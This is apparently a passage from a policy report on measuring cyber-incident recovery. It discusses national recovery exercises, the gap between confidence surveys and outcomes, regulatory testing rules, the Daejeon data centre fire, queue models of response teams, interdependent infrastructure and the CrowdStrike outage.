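Outside help should be as scarce in the exercise as it would be in a real crisis. Baudino describes an earlier Danish test in which a critical IT supplier was down for at least a week and banks couldn't assume they could restore the systems themselves. In the national exercise, suppliers and incident responders would state how many teams they could really send, and operators would wait their turn. Suppose there are 10 teams, each job takes one team three days, and 20 operators ask for help. Half get it at once and the rest wait three days. If 40 operators ask, the last 10 wait nine days.

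#### A common clock

Timing starts at the same moment for everyone and continues through nights and weekends. Observers record the same events for each operator.

| Event | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Organisers announce the fault | Start of the clock |
| The operator asks for outside help, and help arrives | How long the queue is |
| Staff can log in with new accounts | Speed of rebuilding the identity system |
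| The team shows that a backup is clean | Speed of checking data |
| The service reaches its minimum and stays there for 24 hours | Time to minimum viable service |
| A partner organisation agrees to reconnect | The delay that the Bank of England's participants feared |

Regulators should set each operator's minimum service level before the exercise. To test reconnection, operators can exchange dummy payments or dummy blood test results with another participant, which should apply its real approval process.

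The exercise ends after 14 days. Operators that haven't finished count as "more than 14 days", and the organisers should include them in a survival curve instead of dropping them.

#### Observers

Observers should come from another operator in the same sector, ideally in a different region. A hospital engineer can tell when another hospital's team is stuck, and can bring ideas back to their own hospital. Keeping one observer at each of 60 sites around the clock for the first 72 hours takes 540 eight-hour shifts. After that, an automatic hourly record of the service could take over, and the observer would return to check the operator's claim that it has reached its minimum service level. The records need to meet the standard of evidence an auditor would expect.

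The rebuilds themselves would take between 3,000 and 12,000 person-days by the earlier rough estimates. The lower figure is less than the staff time the banks probably spent on the ECB's questionnaire. Small operators would need public money for equipment and staff cover.

#### Published results

For each sector, the organisers would publish the median time to minimum service, the share of operators that met their targets, the share still down after 14 days, and the most common reasons for waiting. Each operator would privately receive its own results and a deadline for repairs. The exercise could run every two years, with half the operators returning and half newly drawn. Results from the returning operators would show whether repairs had worked, and results from the new ones would show whether operators in general were improving or only those that had practised.

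### Do published results help attackers?

Supervisors publish little about these tests because they worry about helping attackers, according to Baudino. For the same reason, the ECB named none of the banks it examined and gave few details of their weaknesses, according to teiss' *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks*.

The worry is justified for results about individual operators. A ransomware gang wants victims who can't wait, and it could use a list of hospitals ranked by recovery time to choose whom to attack first. There is much less reason to worry about sector totals. Attackers already know from the HSE and Synnovis attacks that health services recover slowly, and a national median wouldn't help them get into any particular hospital.

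Publishing recovery times would help attackers less than information regulators already publish, because recovery times don't reveal a way in. The CBEST findings, for example, show that some financial firms' helpdesks barely check who is calling, which suggests to attackers how they might break in. The Bank of England evidently thinks that warning other firms is worth the risk.

Totals and averages can still reveal individual results. If the organisers publish an average of 5 days for 12 hospitals, and 11 of them announce times that add up to 47 days, anyone can work out that the twelfth took 13 days (12 × 5 − 47). Medians and broad bands, such as "3 to 7 days", make this much harder. If a sector has only two or three operators, totals can't conceal individual results, so the organisers should combine the sector's results with another's or report them only to the regulator and a parliamentary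 committee.

The organisers can also give operators time to repair the worst problems before publishing the results. Six months seems reasonable. With a much longer delay, the figures would be out of date and the public could not tell whether the repairs had happened.

Abidi and colleagues' findings weaken the case for naming operators, because banks raised their spending even though the ECB kept their individual results secret. But only published totals can show whether recovery is getting faster, and a regulator that publishes nothing also avoids questions about its own performance.

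The bigger security risk is probably the unpublished file of individual results, which would list the country's slowest operators and why they were slow. The organisers should keep it offline and delete the details of each problem once the operator has fixed it.

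## Checking whether a recovery claim can be believed

Until countries run exercises with outside observers and a common way of timing recovery, most claims about recovery will come from the organisations that would have to recover. Two surveys suggest that these claims are too optimistic. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 900 security leaders, and 90% were very or extremely confident that their organisations could recover from a cyber incident within their recovery time objectives (RTOs). Among organisations that ransomware had hit, only 28% recovered all the affected data, and 44% recovered less than three quarters of it. OpenText (2025) surveyed 1,773 executives and security staff in six countries and found that 95% were confident that they could recover from ransomware, but only 15% of those attacked had fully recovered their data.

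### Is the gap real?

Both companies sell products that protect data, so a wide gap between confidence and outcomes is good for their business. Their figures also compare different things. Veeam's confidence question was about time and its outcome question was about data, and Veeam acknowledges in its full report that its measures are "not identical to RTO performance". A clinic that accepts losing a day of data and restores last night's backup on schedule has met its targets for both recovery time and data loss, but it would still have to answer that it didn't recover everything.

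The 28% also leaves out the victims that did best, because Veeam counted only those whose operations or data the attack had affected, according to StorageNewsletter. Veeam says attackers encrypted or stole data at 56% of the organisations hit. If the 28% applies to roughly that group, about 60% of all victims either had no data encrypted or stolen, or got all of it back (44% + 0.28 × 56%).

Even so, some gap probably exists. In Veeam's survey, 90% of respondents were highly confident, but 43% did not track the results of restore tests. At least 33% must therefore have been highly confident without tracking results (90% + 43% − 100%). The interviews also suggest a gap. At one large US company, the board learned during a tabletop exercise that the company could not recover. A manager at a large company said an earlier recovery had depended mostly on "heroics".

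Neither survey compared an organisation's prediction with its own later result. A regulator or insurer could do that by asking for a predicted recovery time before each test, then dividing the measured time by the prediction. The hospital laboratory in the earlier example predicted 24 hours and took 42, a ratio of 1.75. Jaguar Land Rover first told staff to stay away for 9 days and restarted production after 38, a ratio of 4.2. A few dozen ratios from one sector would show roughly how much to increase the recovery time claimed by an organisation that has never run a test.

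### What the rules require

A rule can require an organisation to have a plan, run a test, or achieve a result. Complying with the rule proves only that the organisation has met that requirement.

| Rule | Plan | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-009, North American grid | Required | Every 15 months, on paper if the utility prefers; every 36 months in a realistic setting for the most critical systems | No time limit |
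| DORA, EU finance | Required | At least yearly for recovery plans; "periodically" for backups | Most firms set their own time limits |
| Proposed US health rule, not in force | Required, with procedures to restore within 72 hours | Yearly for incident response plans | The 72 hours applies to the procedures |

CIP-009 is the reliability standard on recovery plans for the computers that control the high-voltage grid. It requires a utility to test its plan every 15 months, either by recovering from a real incident, running an exercise on equipment, or holding a paper drill. In the same period, the utility must check that a sample of its backup information is usable. Only "high impact" systems, mainly those at the largest control centres, need an operational exercise every 36 months in an environment that resembles the live one. The utility then has 90 days to document what it learned. It could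 take two weeks to recover in that exercise and still comply.

DORA, the EU law that also requires penetration tests, requires financial firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year and after major changes to important systems, using scenarios that include cyberattacks. A firm that restores backups on its own systems must use systems physically and logically separate from the originals, which rules out the easiest test, restoring to the originals. Firms also have to set recovery times that would let them meet agreed service levels in extreme scenarios. But a firm that sets a longer recovery time can pass more easily than a competitor that sets a shorter one, and DORA doesn't require either to publish what it measured.

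The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed new rules for hospitals and other health organisations in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). The rules would require written procedures for restoring certain systems and data within 72 hours, and a compliance audit at least every 12 months. The 72-hour limit would be a useful standard, but a written procedure does not show that an organisation can meet it. Change Healthcare took 15 days to restore even its pharmacy claims. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions, with the projected date for final action moving from May 2026 to July 2027. In the meantime, the existing rule applies, which requires a disaster recovery plan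 but sets no deadline for recovery.

Auditors checking compliance with rules like these mostly confirm that a test took place on time and that someone wrote up the lessons. Anyone relying on a clean audit should therefore ask for the test record, which shows what staff restored, onto which machines, and how long it took. A control centre that tests every 36 months could also face several new generations of attackers' AI models between exercises.

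### The arithmetic of a pass

Even a realistic test proves less than it seems to when it succeeds. If each restore has a probability p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that n straight successes can't rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 successes, this gives 22%. An organisation whose restores failed more than one time in five could still, with some luck, pass every monthly test for a year.

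| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one test a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
| 4 | 53% | 4 months |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 24 | 12% | 2 years |
| 59 | 5% | Nearly 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | Nearly 25 years |

For longer runs, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer. At one exercise every 36 months, a control centre would need more than 30 years to collect 12 results.

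Leaving out a failure changes the result a lot. If a team runs 13 restores and one fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 32%. If the team writes off the failed run as a technical problem, it can report 12 successes out of 12 and a maximum failure rate of 22%.

Recorded recovery times are more informative than pass/fail results. Two teams might each restore a service within 24 hours in all 12 tests, one taking 5 to 7 hours and the other 21 to 23. Their pass rates would be the same, but a single late decision could make the slower team miss the 24-hour target.

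Exposing a bad claim takes far fewer tests than supporting a good one. If half of an organisation's systems can't be restored, testing four at random has a 94% chance of finding at least one that fails. An outsider with a small budget should therefore look for failures rather than try to prove reliability.

### Why attacks break the formula

The formula assumes that the next restore will be like those already tested and that restores succeed or fail independently. Neither assumption holds in an attack. Suppose a hospital restores one server a month for a year, always using the same login directory and backup store. If an attacker took over the directory, all 12 restores would fail together. The hospital has never tested that situation, so its 12 successes can't be used to put a limit on the failure rate in such an attack.

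By the time a hospital finishes 59 monthly restores, it will probably also have replaced some of the software it tested at the start.

An organisation should therefore count its tests by type. Only restores under attack-like conditions, such as no directory service, suspect backups and no help from vendors, are direct evidence about recovery from an attack. Most organisations will have done no more than one or two of these, too few for statistics to be much use.

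The claim then needs an argument about causes to support it. The organisation can list every way the test was easier than a real attack and estimate how much time each difference would add to recovery. For the laboratory, the list would start with detection and investigation. An outsider can challenge each item, which isn't possible with a pass rate alone.

Varying the fault is usually more useful than repeating the same one. A test without a vital server can reveal a dependency that repeated tests with the server running will miss. Repeats are still useful when results depend on things that vary by chance, such as who is on duty or how fast the network copies data.

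### What makes a result credible

Six conditions make a test result easier to believe. None of them requires the outsider to understand the organisation's technology in detail.

| Condition | What an outsider can ask to see |
|---|---|
| Someone independent chose the fault and the date | Who chose them, and when the recovery team found out |
| Outside observers attended | Their names, employers and own notes |
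| The observers logged the times | The original log, including false starts and waiting |
| The staff changed between tests | The rota for each run |
| The organisation reports failures | A list of all planned tests, with a result for each |
| Honest failure carries no penalty | What happened after the last failed test |

The choice of fault matters most, because a team that chooses its own can avoid faults it doesn't know how to fix. An outsider could draw the fault from a list that the organisation has agreed is safe. The date can be a surprise too. South Korea's nuclear operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to practise switching to its recovery centre, according to a review by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, 2026). It aims to switch within four hours. An official from the operator told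 the committee that such drills interrupt services, so they need the support of the head of the organisation. The review gives no measured times, so it is evidence that unannounced drills are practicable but not that the operator meets its four-hour target.

Staff should rotate between tests because a good result may depend on one person. An organisation could run one test with its best engineer unreachable. Anyone who helped plan the fault should not be on the recovery team, since knowing what is broken saves hours of diagnosis.

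A register of planned tests would show which results are missing, which is why medical researchers register trials in advance. Each January, an organisation could send its regulator a list of the year's restore tests. By the end of the year, every entry would need a recovery time, a note that the test failed or a reason for cancellation. A team that stops a test after a bad start and begins again the next day would have to record two attempts.

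The last condition is the hardest for regulators to accept. If a manager could lose a bonus or a company its licence over a slow recovery, the manager has a strong reason to test something small. It makes more sense to punish falsified records, skipped tests and unrepaired problems. But a hospital that fails the same test three years running should face consequences if it hasn't fixed the cause.

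An organisation that can't meet all six conditions should probably start by having someone independent choose the fault, then move on to the register. Both are inexpensive, and outside observers add little if the organisation has designed the test to succeed.

### South Korea's data centre fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, run by the National Information Resources Service. Workers were moving the batteries to the basement to make the computer rooms safer. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and all 709 systems at the centre stopped. According to the committee's review, full recovery came on 30 December, 95 days later.

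Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Promised Within 3 Hours... But There Was No Backup* reports that in 2024 the government set guidelines for restoring its most important class of systems within two hours and the next class within three. But only 28 of the 647 systems then listed at Daejeon had spare servers ready to take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). An interior ministry official blamed a lack of money.

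An auditor could have discovered this by asking staff to start one randomly chosen system at another site. Of the 647 systems, 619 had no spare server, so the test would have had a 96% chance of picking one of them.

TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The exception was the G-Drive, where about 191,000 civil servants kept 858 terabytes of work files, and those files are all lost. For the other systems, the problem was often that staff had the data but nothing to run it on. An official at the centre told the committee that restoring backups by hand and bringing in new equipment took a lot of time.

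#### The warnings

The government had reasons to doubt its own targets well before the fire. After a fire at a private data centre took down the messaging service KakaoTalk in October 2022, the government ordered private operators to separate batteries from computers. It did not do the same at its own centre, whose head said at the time that government systems were different.

In November 2023, a faulty router disrupted 189 government systems. State auditors later found that the rules required staff to fix the fault within 105 minutes, but the outage lasted two days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings on 2023 National Communications Network*. The measured recovery time was about 27 times the limit. The control room routinely kept its alert window closed, so nobody noticed the first warning for nearly seven hours. The government still set its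 two-hour and three-hour guidelines the following year, without the standby systems they depended on.

The auditors published these findings on 29 September 2025, three days after the fire started. The 2023 outage had already led the government to change its plans for a backup centre in Gongju so that the centre could run systems in parallel with Daejeon. Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed* reports that the centre was first planned in 2008 and due for completion in 2012. The building was finished in May 2023, but when the fire started the centre hadn't opened and could only store copies of data.

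In March 2024, one agency asked for a recovery system for a top-priority service. A month later, the data centre refused the request until there was a policy on such systems. Five months before the fire, the centre also turned down a fire safety inspection because its server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

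#### The recovery

Three days after the fire, the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 destroyed systems (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). Staff finished restoring systems at Daejeon on day 49. Another 16 systems had to move to a centre in Daegu, and the last returned to service on day 95.

State auditors later found that the centre's 2025 manual did not set target recovery times by level of importance. Staff began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four. The auditors put the total damage at about 351 billion won, while the centre estimated 60 billion for direct damage and clean-up.

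The cabinet also took until 21 October, day 25, to approve the first emergency funds, mostly to buy servers and storage. A restore test that starts with blank machines in the room leaves out this kind of delay, so an organisation without spares should add the time needed to order, pay for and receive new equipment.

Recovery from a cyberattack could take more or less time than these 95 days. Staff had to clear soot from equipment and repair power and cooling, which an attack wouldn't usually require, but they had no intruder to deal with. The missing standby servers and the missing order of priorities would have slowed recovery in either case.

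#### The new targets

The committee proposed new targets in February 2026. The most critical systems, such as the population register, would have to return within an hour, essential public services within 3 to 12 hours, and important administrative systems within one to five days. Officials and experts argued over these numbers, according to its minutes. The interior ministry wanted to allow time to move equipment for older systems. One member thought the ministry's limits of 12 hours and five days were too long for cloud services, but hard to meet where staff would have to buy new servers through government procurement. One of the few measured figures in the minutes came from the national health insurer, whose standby system takes 1.5 hours on average to start.

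The government also planned to require realistic recovery drills at least once a year from April 2026. This is a clear improvement, but the requirement covers only institutions that already have a recovery system, so the least prepared are exempt. They could still hold a simpler drill, such as restoring one system from backup onto a rented server.

In October 2026 the interior ministry repeated the one-hour recovery goal for its most important systems, according to *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026). *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (이데일리, 2026) reports that recovery systems for 97 of the main services at Daejeon are due in stages by 2028. For services still waiting, one hour is only a target. As each system is finished, the ministry could publish the date of its last unannounced switch to the standby site and how long it took.

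## Estimating recovery for a whole society

To estimate how quickly a country would recover from a large cyberattack, a government has to work out how much the victims would delay one another. They would compete for the same vendors and response firms. They would also need electricity, phones and a way to pay suppliers, and the companies that provide these may be victims too. Adding up each operator's recovery time would miss these delays, even if every operator ran honest tests and published the results.

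### A queue for response teams

Suppose a country has 40 teams that can rebuild an organisation's systems after an attack, and each recovery takes one team 10 days. In a month with 20 victims, none would have to wait for a team, even if all the attacks came on the same day. The 40 victims in the severe scenario would also each get a team immediately.

In the extreme scenario, attackers hit 400 organisations at once. The teams restore the first 40 by day 10, the next 40 by day 20, and the last 40 by day 100. The average victim is back on day 55, the mean of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. For n victims, c teams and d days per recovery, when n is a multiple of c:

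last recovery = d × n ÷ c

average recovery = d × (n ÷ c + 1) ÷ 2

Any of the 400 organisations would recover in 10 days when tested alone, but in the attack the average victim also waits 45 days for a team.

| 400 victims at once | Last victim recovers | Average victim recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 teams, 10 days per recovery | Day 100 | Day 55 |
| Twice as many teams | Day 50 | Day 30 |
| Half the work per victim, for instance with AI assistance | Day 50 | Day 27.5 |
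| Half of the victims recover in 10 days without outside help | Day 50 | Day 20 |

Each of the three improvements brings the last recovery forward to day 50, but the average victim gains most when half of the victims don't need a team, because those victims never join the queue. This is a good reason to test recovery without vendors, and it suggests that training operators' own staff could do more than hiring national response teams.

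No published measurement shows that AI assistance halves the work of a recovery. AI may also be unable to shorten some of the 10 days, such as time spent waiting for a delivery or for a partner's permission to reconnect. If AI halves only 6 of the 10 days, each recovery takes 7 days, the last victim recovers on day 70 and the average victim on day 38.5. Teams could finish sooner if they started on the next victim while they waited.

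The time a society needs to recover depends on when attacks happen as well as how many there are. The 40 teams finish four recoveries a day, or 120 in a 30-day month. If the 400 attacks came at a steady four a day for 100 days, nobody would wait for a team. If more than 120 came each month, the queue would grow for as long as that rate continued. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) simulates a similar problem for an insurer that can help five policyholders a day, in a model where each attack makes others more likely. The number of new attacks exceeded the insurer's capacity more often when nobody acted to slow the spread. A warning that gives most organisations time to disconnect could therefore shorten the national recovery without adding teams.

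### What the model leaves out

The model treats all victims as equal, so it leaves out the order in which teams help them, which matters a great deal in reality. Suppose 200 of the 400 victims need 5 days of a team's time and the other 200 need 15. If the teams take the small jobs first, victims recover after 42.5 days on average. If they take the large jobs first, the average is 67.5 days. The last victim recovers on day 100 either way.

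Restoring the quickest jobs first isn't always best, because a longer job may help more people per day of work. If a clinic serves 10,000 people and needs 5 days, each day of work helps 2,000 people. A hospital that serves 90,000 and needs 15 days helps 6,000 per day, so it should be restored first. Power companies seem to do something similar. *Heterogeneous recovery from large scale power failures* (2020) found that crews often quickly repaired faults affecting more than 100 customers, while many small faults waited a long time. That is probably the right order, although it leaves some villages without power for longer.

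The estimate also assumes that the 40 teams are identical and can start work anywhere immediately. *A Review on Response Strategies in Infrastructure Network Restoration* (2024) notes that published models of repair crews commonly make the same simplifications. Ignoring travel matters little for office systems, which specialists can partly rebuild remotely, but a team repairing wind farms could spend much of its time travelling. Teams also get tired. If each recovery takes 12 days instead of 10 from the sixth round onwards, the last victim waits until day 110.

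Spare parts may also run out before the crews finish, as in the earlier example of the Polish wind and solar farms. If each of the 400 victims needed a new controller, suppliers had 100 in stock and the factory made 20 a week, the last controller would arrive on day 105, even with twice as many teams.

Finally, the model leaves out the ordinary attacks that would continue alongside the large one. If those attacks add 20 victims a month, helping them takes up a sixth of the teams' capacity, and the queue takes about 120 days to clear instead of 100.

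The figures of 40 teams and 10 days are only illustrations. To replace them, a government would have to collect at least six numbers.

| Number | Where to get it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that could start work on the same day | Response firms | Asking their customers, who may be counting on the same team |
| Days of a team's time per victim, by type of organisation | Timed tests and insurers' records of incidents | Using the time one victim took, including its wait |
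| Share of victims that can recover without outside help | Tests in which staff may not call vendors | Accepting the operators' own estimates |
| Stocks of critical spares, and how fast factories can make more | Manufacturers | Counting one warehouse several times |
| People who depend on each operator | Sector regulators | Ranking operators by revenue |
| How long each service lasts without power, phones or payments | Isolation tests | Reading the fuel tank's capacity off a plan |

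Adding up hospitals' recovery plans can badly overstate how many response teams are available. If 30 hospitals have contracts with a response firm that has eight teams, and each plan relies on getting one, the plans together require 30 teams. An auditor who reads only one plan would not see the shortage.

Power companies show that the records needn't be expensive. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (2020) used utilities' ordinary records of when each component failed and when crews restored it to calculate how fast repairs went, how long they took, and how many customer-hours were lost. The last figure is the area between the curves of cumulative failures and cumulative repairs. In the example of 400 victims, this area is 400 × 55 = 22,000 days of lost service, if each victim provides no service until it recovers. A cyber agency could draw both curves if victims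 reported only the dates their service stopped and returned.

### How power, telecoms and payments delay one another

Services depend on one another, which adds delays that extra teams can't remove. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, Newsweek, 2026) describes a 2018 National Infrastructure Advisory Council study of catastrophic power cuts. The council, which advised the US president, warned that a hospital given priority for electricity might still be unable to work if its water and sewage systems were down. It also found that people didn't understand well enough how sectors depend on one another or how long services could run without power.

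A small example shows how the delays build up. An attack takes down power, telecoms and payments on the same day. In separate tests, with everything else working, the power company recovered in 4 days, the telecoms company in 3 and the banks in 2. In the attack, three rules apply:

- Power crews work at half speed without phones, because they have to carry messages by road.
- Telecoms engineers can repair their systems on generators, but the phone masts need mains electricity.
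- Banks have generators of their own, but can't start their 2 days of work until they can exchange data.

The power company now needs 8 days instead of 4. The telecoms company finishes its repairs on day 3 and then waits 5 days for electricity. The banks start on day 8 and finish on day 10. The country therefore takes 10 days to recover, whereas an estimate based on the longest of the three tests would have been 4 days.

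| | Power | Telecoms | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tested alone | Day 4 | Day 3 | Day 2 |
| All three attacked | Day 8 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
| Power crews have their own radios | Day 4 | Day 4 | Day 6 |
| Masts have generators and enough fuel | Day 5.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
| Both | Day 4 | Day 3 | Day 5 |

Either radios or generators alone would cut the total from 10 days to about 6, even though neither makes anyone better at rebuilding computers. Having both is only slightly better than having just the generators. These results depend on the invented numbers, but a country could use measured times to find its own weak points in the same way.

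A payment outage can also delay recovery of the other two. The masts need fuel deliveries until the grid returns, and a fuel company may refuse to deliver if nobody can pay. The banks then can't recover until the phones work, the phones can't work without fuel, and the fuel company won't deliver until the banks recover. A test at any one of the three companies would not reveal this loop. The government may be able to prevent it simply by signing a guarantee in advance that it will pay the fuel bills later.

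Most operators' evidence belongs in the "tested alone" row. To measure the second row, the power company would repeat its rebuild with the phones switched off, and the banks would time how long their own work takes once the network returns. Neither test needs all three sectors to take part together, although a national exercise would show whether the rules are right.

### AI services as a shared dependency

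Many sectors are starting to depend on the same few AI companies. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to running the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also needs data centres, power, water and telecoms, so AI and infrastructure can each delay the other's recovery. The paper compares this growing dependence with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and predicts that people will have fewer chances to step in as AI replaces their work.

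That last point could matter most for recovery. A grid operator that loses its AI forecasting tool can go back to the old method if someone on the shift still knows it, but after five years without practice, perhaps nobody does. The days-by-hand test described earlier would reveal this loss of skill if testers switched off the AI services along with the rest of the automation.

Response teams have the same problem. In the example with 400 victims, AI assistance that halves the work moves the last recovery from day 100 to day 50. Suppose response firms rely on this and cut their teams from 40 to 32. If the AI service then fails in the same attack, the last victim recovers on day 130 and the average one on day 68, which is worse than if the firms had never used AI. They could avoid this by keeping a capable open-weight model that works offline on their own machines. A national estimate should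 include one calculation with AI assistance and one without.

*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), a model for insurers, offers a useful way to measure this dependence. It separates the length of the provider's outage from the time a customer needs to switch to a backup, and from the extra time the customer needs to get back to normal after the provider returns. If an AI service is down for 12 hours, a company that can switch to another model in 4 hours loses 4 hours, while a company that can't switch and then needs two days to clear its backlog loses 60 hours. Each customer can measure its switching time in an afternoon by blocking the service, along with any backup model that runs in the same provider's data centre.

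The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the AI sector designated as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on its security, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group argues that one attack on AI companies or their data centres could spread through several industries. Designation would bring federal help, but it would do less for recovery than a list of which power, water and telecoms companies use which AI provider. Neither the proposal, as SC Media describes it, nor the opening of the Carnegie paper includes such a list.

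### The CrowdStrike outage as a natural experiment

On 19 July 2024, thousands of organisations had to recover from the same fault at once. CrowdStrike, a security company, had sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

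At first, someone had to repair each computer by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. It reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the programs it runs on customers' machines, were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These figures overstate the recovery because they compare the sensors online with all those online the week before, including any that never crashed. If half of the sensors had crashed, 97% online would mean that 94% of the crashed machines were back. The number online also varies by about 1% from week to week, so nobody can tell from the 99% figure when the last machines returned.

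The recovery was still fast for its size. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 266,000 eight-hour working days. A national pool of 40 teams with ten people each would have needed 664 working days. The recovery took less than two weeks because customers' own IT staff did much of the work at the same time, using published instructions. This supports the queue model's finding that having more victims who can recover without a specialist matters more than having more specialists.

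The best measurements come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of US hospitals' internet-facing systems that the researchers were already running every few hours to look for ransomware attacks. They compared how each hospital's systems responded to the scans with the normal pattern over the previous two weeks. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed disruptions right after the CrowdStrike update.

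Among the 553 hospitals whose network addresses showed the disruption, 321 (58%) recovered within 6 hours and 43 (8%) took more than 48 hours. The connections through which other programs request patient records failed at 52 healthcare organisations, for a median of 5.1 hours. That median is imprecise because the researchers scanned the connections only every two and a half hours.

Tully and colleagues couldn't observe what happened inside the hospitals. Some staff may have had access to their records while the public connection was down, and others may have had a working connection but dead computers on the wards. The researchers identified 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services as directly relevant to patients, and couldn't classify many others. Still, they measured recovery at hundreds of hospitals without asking any of them to fill in a form. They know of no organisation that monitors the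 country's hospital systems like this in near real time.

Most US airlines recovered quickly, but Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days and didn't return to normal until 25 July. The same fault hit its competitors on the same morning, so the difference came from Delta's own systems and how it recovered them.

A cyberattack on the scale of the July 2024 outage would almost certainly take longer to recover from, because teams would also have to deal with an intruder. The recovery times measured in that outage are therefore useful as a lower limit. A hospital that needed more than 48 hours to recover should be among the first to run a full recovery test. If it claims it could recover from ransomware in 24 hours, its regulator should ask for the evidence.

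### The outages of November 2026

Several large US outages occurred within little more than a week in November 2026. Skinner lists a daylong Microsoft outage, an hours-long nationwide halt to flights, failed bank transactions, and problems at Apple and the National Security Agency. A theft of JPMorgan Chase customer data became public around the same time.

Officials have said they found no evidence that these outages were connected or that attackers caused the wider pattern. They blamed the halt to flights on problems during an upgrade of ageing equipment. Officials made these statements within days, so they are weaker evidence than a finished investigation, and members of Congress from both parties have asked for more information. But nothing public points to a common attacker, so these outages shouldn't count in a baseline as an attack on many victims at once.

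Pressure to patch quickly could have contributed to the outages even if they had no common cause. In Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, blames the outages on organisations rushing out updates, sometimes without testing them properly. Theresa Payton, a former White House technology chief, describes a choice between patching at machine speed, which can break essential systems, and leaving them open to attackers who use AI. This is plausible, since attackers now exploit flaws within days of disclosure, but both are outsiders giving their opinions. The flight halt, at least, seems to have had more to do with old equipment.

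If outages caused by hurried repairs become more common, recovery capacity will matter even when attackers fail. A government could learn from each outage at little cost by timing the recovery as it would in a national exercise. So far, press accounts give only rough durations. The US scale for cyber incidents, which runs from level zero ("white") to level five ("black"), grades how serious the consequences are but doesn't record recovery times.

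### Indicators of societal resilience

Without recovery times, researchers have tried to estimate resilience from existing statistics. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt for AI. It sorts a country's characteristics into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources for responding and recovering right after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies. Each group has indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things that are hard to measure directly.

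Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. For the cyber part, they found that 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced an attack, compared with an average of 19.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used the 1.8 million software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals. Only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024, yet a UN agency's index placed Australia in its top tier.

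The trial shows how hard it is to turn such figures into a judgement. Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score, and said that without a baseline they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were adequate. Two of the indicators, the 15% and the top-tier ranking, suggest opposite conclusions, and the framework has no way to decide between them.

The developer count is a particularly weak guide to recovery, because most people who write code have never rebuilt a login directory. If one Australian developer in 10,000 could join a response team, the country would have 180 such people, or 18 teams of ten, and the last of 400 victims would recover on day 230. If one in 1,000 could join, the same number of developers would provide 180 teams, and the last victim would recover on day 30.

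None of the cyber indicators in the trial is a recovery time. The trial describes Australia's coping capacity using the developer count and accounts of its response centre, its plans and its system for sharing threat data. These are worth having, but the HSE case showed that the existence of a national body is a poor guide to the speed of recovery. The framework is more useful for deciding what to test. The 15%, for example, is a good reason to start with government systems. The framework's designers call it a preliminary input to broader assessments, which seems right.

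*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework, with 16 indicators, to companies that offer AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The researchers searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence of each indicator and found 142 relevant excerpts. Two of the indicators are closely related to recovery. "Rapid intervention" covers stopping an agent that is doing harm, and "error remediation" covers undoing the harm afterwards. The documents were weaker where a commitment might cost the company money, such as compensating people an agent has harmed.

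The method measures what a company discloses. Simons and colleagues say they can't verify whether Microsoft does what it writes, and that a missing statement doesn't prove a missing practice. A company could also raise its result by publishing more documents. In a simpler, direct test, testers could have an agent make wrong changes to 1,000 dummy records, then time how long the company takes to stop the agent and how long until all the records are correct again.

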